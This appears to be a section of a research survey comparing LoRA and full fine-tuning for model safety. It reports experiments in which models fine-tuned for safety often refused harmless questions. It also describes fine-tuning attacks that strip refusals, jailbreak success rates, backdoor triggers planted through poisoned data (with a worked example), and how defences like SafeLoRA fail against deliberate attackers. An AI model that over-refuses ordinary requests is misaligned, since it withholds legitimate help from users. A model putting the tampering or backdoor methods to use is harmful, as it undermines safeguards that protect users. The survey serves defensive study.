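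Zhang and colleagues trained four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights on harmful answers and tested them on 1,900 harmful requests. LoRA, QLoRA and AdaLoRA weakened refusals to a similar degree, and IA3 hardly did. The model mattered as much as the method, since Gemma 2 largely kept its refusals under all four methods. LoRA also reduced the models' general ability somewhat, lowering their average score on four tests from 74.7 to 68.5, while AdaLoRA lowered it only to 73.9. The researchers mostly used their training software's default settings and trained the preference objectives at a different learning rate from the other methods, so careful tuning might change the ranking.

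Zhang and colleagues also tried to restore refusals by training on safe answers. DPO did this best overall for Llama-3.1-8B, though it lowered general scores and worked less well on models made unsafe with LoRA or QLoRA. For Gemma 2, which had resisted the harmful training, further safety training with LoRA made the model slightly less safe. When they alternated harmful and safety training for five rounds on Llama, both became less effective and general ability gradually declined. Each round's adapter stays merged in the weights, and they point out that its effects persist into later rounds. Repeating the experiment with full fine-tuning would show whether this build-up is specific to adapters.

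### A benchmark that runs both methods

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, fine-tuned the same 21 open models with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, both on harmless data and on harmful data. For each pairing of model and method, an automated search tried 40 configurations and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which rates how far an answer complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it is.

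This design gives both methods the same search and the same limit on lost capability. Without that limit, some models scored as very harmful even though they had lost the abilities that would make their answers useful.

For each of the 21 models, at least one of nine kinds of tampering, which included LoRA and full fine-tuning, raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Because this is the worst case for each model, it shows how fragile the models are but not whether LoRA or full fine-tuning does more damage. The benchmark also searched for the settings that did the most harm, as an attacker would, whereas a company fine-tuning a model on harmless data would choose the settings that work best for its task. The benchmark's results for harmless data are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what ordinary users should expect.

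### Adding safety training

Developers also fine-tune models to refuse more by training them on harmful requests paired with refusals. This often lowers the model's other scores, a side effect researchers call the safety tax. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used each method to train three chat models on the same 4,000 safety examples. For full fine-tuning, they also tried mixing in 12,000 general examples. The table shows how often jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) succeeded on one benchmark, along with scores on MMLU and maths problems.

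| Model and training | Successful jailbreaks | MMLU | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 40.1% | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Full fine-tuning, safety data | 0.1% | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| Full fine-tuning, mixed data | 16.3% | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| LoRA, safety data | 7.8% | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 18.3% | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, safety data | 0.1% | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, mixed data | 15.3% | 63.4 | 42.0 |
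| LoRA, safety data | 0.5% | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B, before | 56.7% | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| Full fine-tuning, safety data | 0.0% | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Full fine-tuning, mixed data | 29.4% | 55.5 | 14.4 |
| LoRA, safety data | 7.2% | 53.4 | 12.6 |

On the same safety data, full fine-tuning blocked almost every jailbreak but badly damaged two of the three models. LoRA blocked most jailbreaks and left the models' scores close to where they started. On mixed data, LoRA blocked more jailbreaks than full fine-tuning in all three models.

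Much of the damage probably came from excessive refusal rather than lost knowledge. When Mou and colleagues read the answers, they found that the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless questions. Llama's coding score also fell only from 68.6 to 66.3, while its MMLU score fell by 45 points. A model that had lost its general abilities would probably have lost its coding ability too.

LoRA's advantage is less clear with DPO. After training on safety data alone, 29.4% of jailbreaks still succeeded against Qwen with LoRA, compared with 16.0% with full fine-tuning. For Mistral the figures were 40.0% and 0.1%, although full fine-tuning also wiped out Mistral's MMLU score. LoRA may therefore keep more ability partly because it changes the model's behaviour less.

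Xue and Mirzasoleiman address this by comparing whole training runs. They trained three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests. The models had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They saved a checkpoint after every epoch, five for full fine-tuning and ten for LoRA, and plotted each checkpoint's safety against its scores in maths, science and coding. LoRA matched the safety of full fine-tuning and kept reasoning close to the original level, with slight drops in a few cases, such as the largest model's coding. A rank-one adapter on the MLP modules performed as well as higher-rank adapters or better.

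The two methods did not train equally strongly, however. Both used a learning rate of 0.00005, which is high for full fine-tuning and very low for LoRA. The rank-one LoRA runs had an alpha of 16, so they initially trained like runs with an alpha of 32 and a learning rate of 0.000025. LoRA's learning rate is usually ten times that of full fine-tuning, which would be 0.0005 here, or 20 times that equivalent rate. Full fine-tuning might also have kept more of the reasoning at a lower learning rate. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, tuning the learning rate was enough to remove an apparent gap between the methods.

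Over-refusal probably affects these results as well. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed a prefix from the coding tests that pushed every model straight into writing code, because it hid frequent refusals by the fully fine-tuned models. The lower coding scores are therefore partly due to refusals of ordinary questions. These refusals still make the model less useful, but they may be easier to fix than lost reasoning ability.

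### Why might LoRA interfere less?

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their result with a simplified mathematical model. In it, the old ability and the new safety behaviour are two linear maps that respond to inputs in separate directions, and every input also contains a little noise in the other directions. This noise makes any remaining part of the old map add a small error on the new task. Full fine-tuning, trained until it can improve no further, removes that error by erasing the old map completely.

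LoRA can change only r directions. It uses as many as it needs to learn the new behaviour, and any that are left over erase the strongest parts of the old map. The theory gives an approximate limit on the damage:

share of the old ability lost ≤ (r − rank needed for the new task) / stable rank of the old map

When safety needs one direction and the adapter has rank 4, three directions are left over. If the old map has a stable rank of 118.5, one of the values in their simulations, the loss is at most 3/118.5, or 2.5%. If its stable rank is 15.5, the loss is at most 19%. LoRA should therefore work best when the new behaviour is simple and the old ability is spread over many directions. They argue that this is true when the new behaviour is refusal and the old ability is reasoning.

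As a check, they added refusals to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and measured how well it still followed instructions. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off. They attribute this to instruction following being simpler than reasoning. But the models in Mou and colleagues' experiments were also ordinary chat models, and LoRA preserved their abilities well. The difference could come from model size or the choice of tests. Mou and colleagues also found that rank had only a slight effect, and that very low ranks reduced the models' abilities more, whereas the theory predicts they should reduce them less.

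Mou and colleagues have a different explanation, based on the weights. LoRA's updates were larger than those of full fine-tuning in most layers, yet did less damage. Mou and colleagues compared the eight strongest input directions of each update with the eight strongest of the original weight matrix. The highest similarity was usually below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts safety into a separate set of directions that doesn't interfere with existing abilities.

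This evidence is weaker than it looks. LoRA's low similarity is not far from what chance would produce, since the highest similarity among 64 random pairs of directions in a 4096-dimensional space would be about 0.04. The comparison also covers only eight of the original matrix's thousands of directions. Intruder dimensions resemble none of the original directions and still cause some of LoRA's forgetting, so an update that differs from those directions isn't necessarily harmless. The update's strength probably matters too.

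### Defences built for LoRA

Several defences try to stop fine-tuning from weakening refusals by restricting the adapter. SafeLoRA, which *Safe LoRA* (2024) introduced, is one of the simplest because it needs no extra data or training. It works on each weight matrix in turn:

1. Subtract the weights of the base model, which has had no safety training, from those of the released chat model. The difference, V, shows how instruction and safety training changed the matrix.
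2. Use V to build a projection matrix C, which keeps the part of an update that lies along the directions in V and removes the rest.
3. Fine-tune with LoRA as usual, which gives an update BA.
4. Calculate C·BA and its cosine similarity to BA.
5. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, replace BA with C·BA. Otherwise, leave BA alone.

Suppose safety training changed only the first of a matrix's two output directions. An update of (3, 4) becomes (3, 0) after projection, and the cosine between the two is 3/5 = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, SafeLoRA would use the projected update. An update of (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.8, so SafeLoRA would leave it unchanged.

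Changes along these directions should be less likely to disturb refusals, but this isn't guaranteed. A projection keeps movement both ways along a line, so it would also keep a change that partly reversed the safety training. *Safe LoRA* warns that attackers who know how the method works might get around it.

In tests by Li and colleagues on models trained on Alpaca at rank 16, SafeLoRA reduced the rate of unsafe answers from 23.7% to 15.7% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 82.5% to 63.0% for Mistral-7B. SaLoRA did much better on the Llama models, but Li and colleagues designed SaLoRA and tested it on requests from the benchmark they had used to build it.

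*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports a separate test of SaLoRA. After training on harmless data, the small Llama model refused 99% of harmful requests with SaLoRA and 95% with plain LoRA. When the training data included harmful examples, 94 to 96% of attacks succeeded against plain LoRA and 84 to 88% against SaLoRA. SaLoRA therefore seems useful against accidental damage but offers little protection against deliberate attacks.

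Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, question whether one fixed set of safety directions can protect every model. For professional fields such as medicine and law, they trained pairs of adapters that differed only in whether the training data included safety examples. Subtracting one adapter from the other gave the correction that made that adapter safe. The corrections for different fields were almost at right angles, so their repair method, NeWTral, learns a separate correction for each adapter. It reduced the average attack success rate from about 70% to 13% while keeping 88% of the specialist knowledge. The base models had never learned to refuse, so the experiment tests adding refusals, not preserving them.

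These results provide little evidence about full fine-tuning. SaLoRA filters an adapter's output, and a fully fine-tuned model has no adapter. NeWTral takes A and B as input, so it can't process a full update. SafeLoRA's projection would work on any update, as would the one in AsFT, a related method that keeps every training step close to the safety directions. But Mou and colleagues found that a full update spreads over hundreds of directions and can overlap with the original weights very differently than a LoRA update does, so a threshold chosen for LoRA may remove too much or too little. Full fine-tuning can also change weights that usually have no adapter, such as those that turn tokens into vectors.

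These defences also rely on the person doing the fine-tuning to apply them. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can do so, but someone who downloads a model can use another method. For open models, the developer has to build the protection in before release, and Hossain and colleagues found that five such protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed against at least one kind of tampering. They also cite a review which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps, while the best result under independent testing was several hundred.

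### Poisoned training data

Fine-tuning can also damage a model when someone has tampered with the training data. Untargeted poisoning adds wrong answers to make the model worse overall, while a backdoor attack plants a hidden trigger. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* that LoRA is more robust than full fine-tuning to backdoor attacks but less robust to untargeted poisoning.

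Their argument is about how much training on one example changes the model's answer to another. In full fine-tuning, this effect depends on the similarity of the two inputs to a layer, measured by x · x′. LoRA first multiplies the inputs by A, so the effect depends on (Ax) · (Ax′) instead. Since A keeps only r directions, inputs that differ only in other directions produce the same adapter output.

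Suppose LoRA's matrix A keeps only the first two of three numbers. A clean input is (1, 1, 0), and the same input with a trigger is (1, 1, 3). Full fine-tuning can treat them differently because their cosine similarity is only 0.43. After A, both become (1, 1), so the adapter can't learn to respond differently to the trigger. The same loss of detail makes wrong labels more harmful. An input with a wrong label looks more like its correctly labelled neighbours, so training on it shifts their answers further in the wrong direction.

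Liang and colleagues tested this on BERT-large, an older model that classifies text, using six tasks with two possible labels and five runs per setting. When they flipped some training labels at random, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, and the gap widened as they flipped more labels. The gap was small on film reviews and larger on tasks that compare two pieces of text. When they planted a backdoor, LoRA was up to 30% more accurate than full fine-tuning on two of the tasks and about as accurate on a test of grammar. The two methods did equally well on test data without the trigger.

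As the theory predicts, higher-rank adapters resisted wrong labels better but backdoors less well. However, the high-rank adapters used a tenth of the learning rate of the low-rank ones, so rank may not be the only cause.

The theory also assumes that A hardly changes during training. But Goel found that A can align with the gradient within a few steps, so an adapter could learn to detect a trigger that it would miss at the start. Liang and colleagues suggest a similar reason why the size of A's random starting values had almost no effect on resistance to wrong labels, contrary to prediction.

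There is less evidence from chat models. Liang and colleagues support their argument with further experiments on generative models. Petrowitsch and colleagues' backdoor experiment also supports it, since full fine-tuning produced the stronger backdoor, but they did not match training strength between the two methods. To defend against backdoors, Liang and colleagues recommend the lowest LoRA rank that still learns the task, although in their experiments this left a model more vulnerable to wrong labels.
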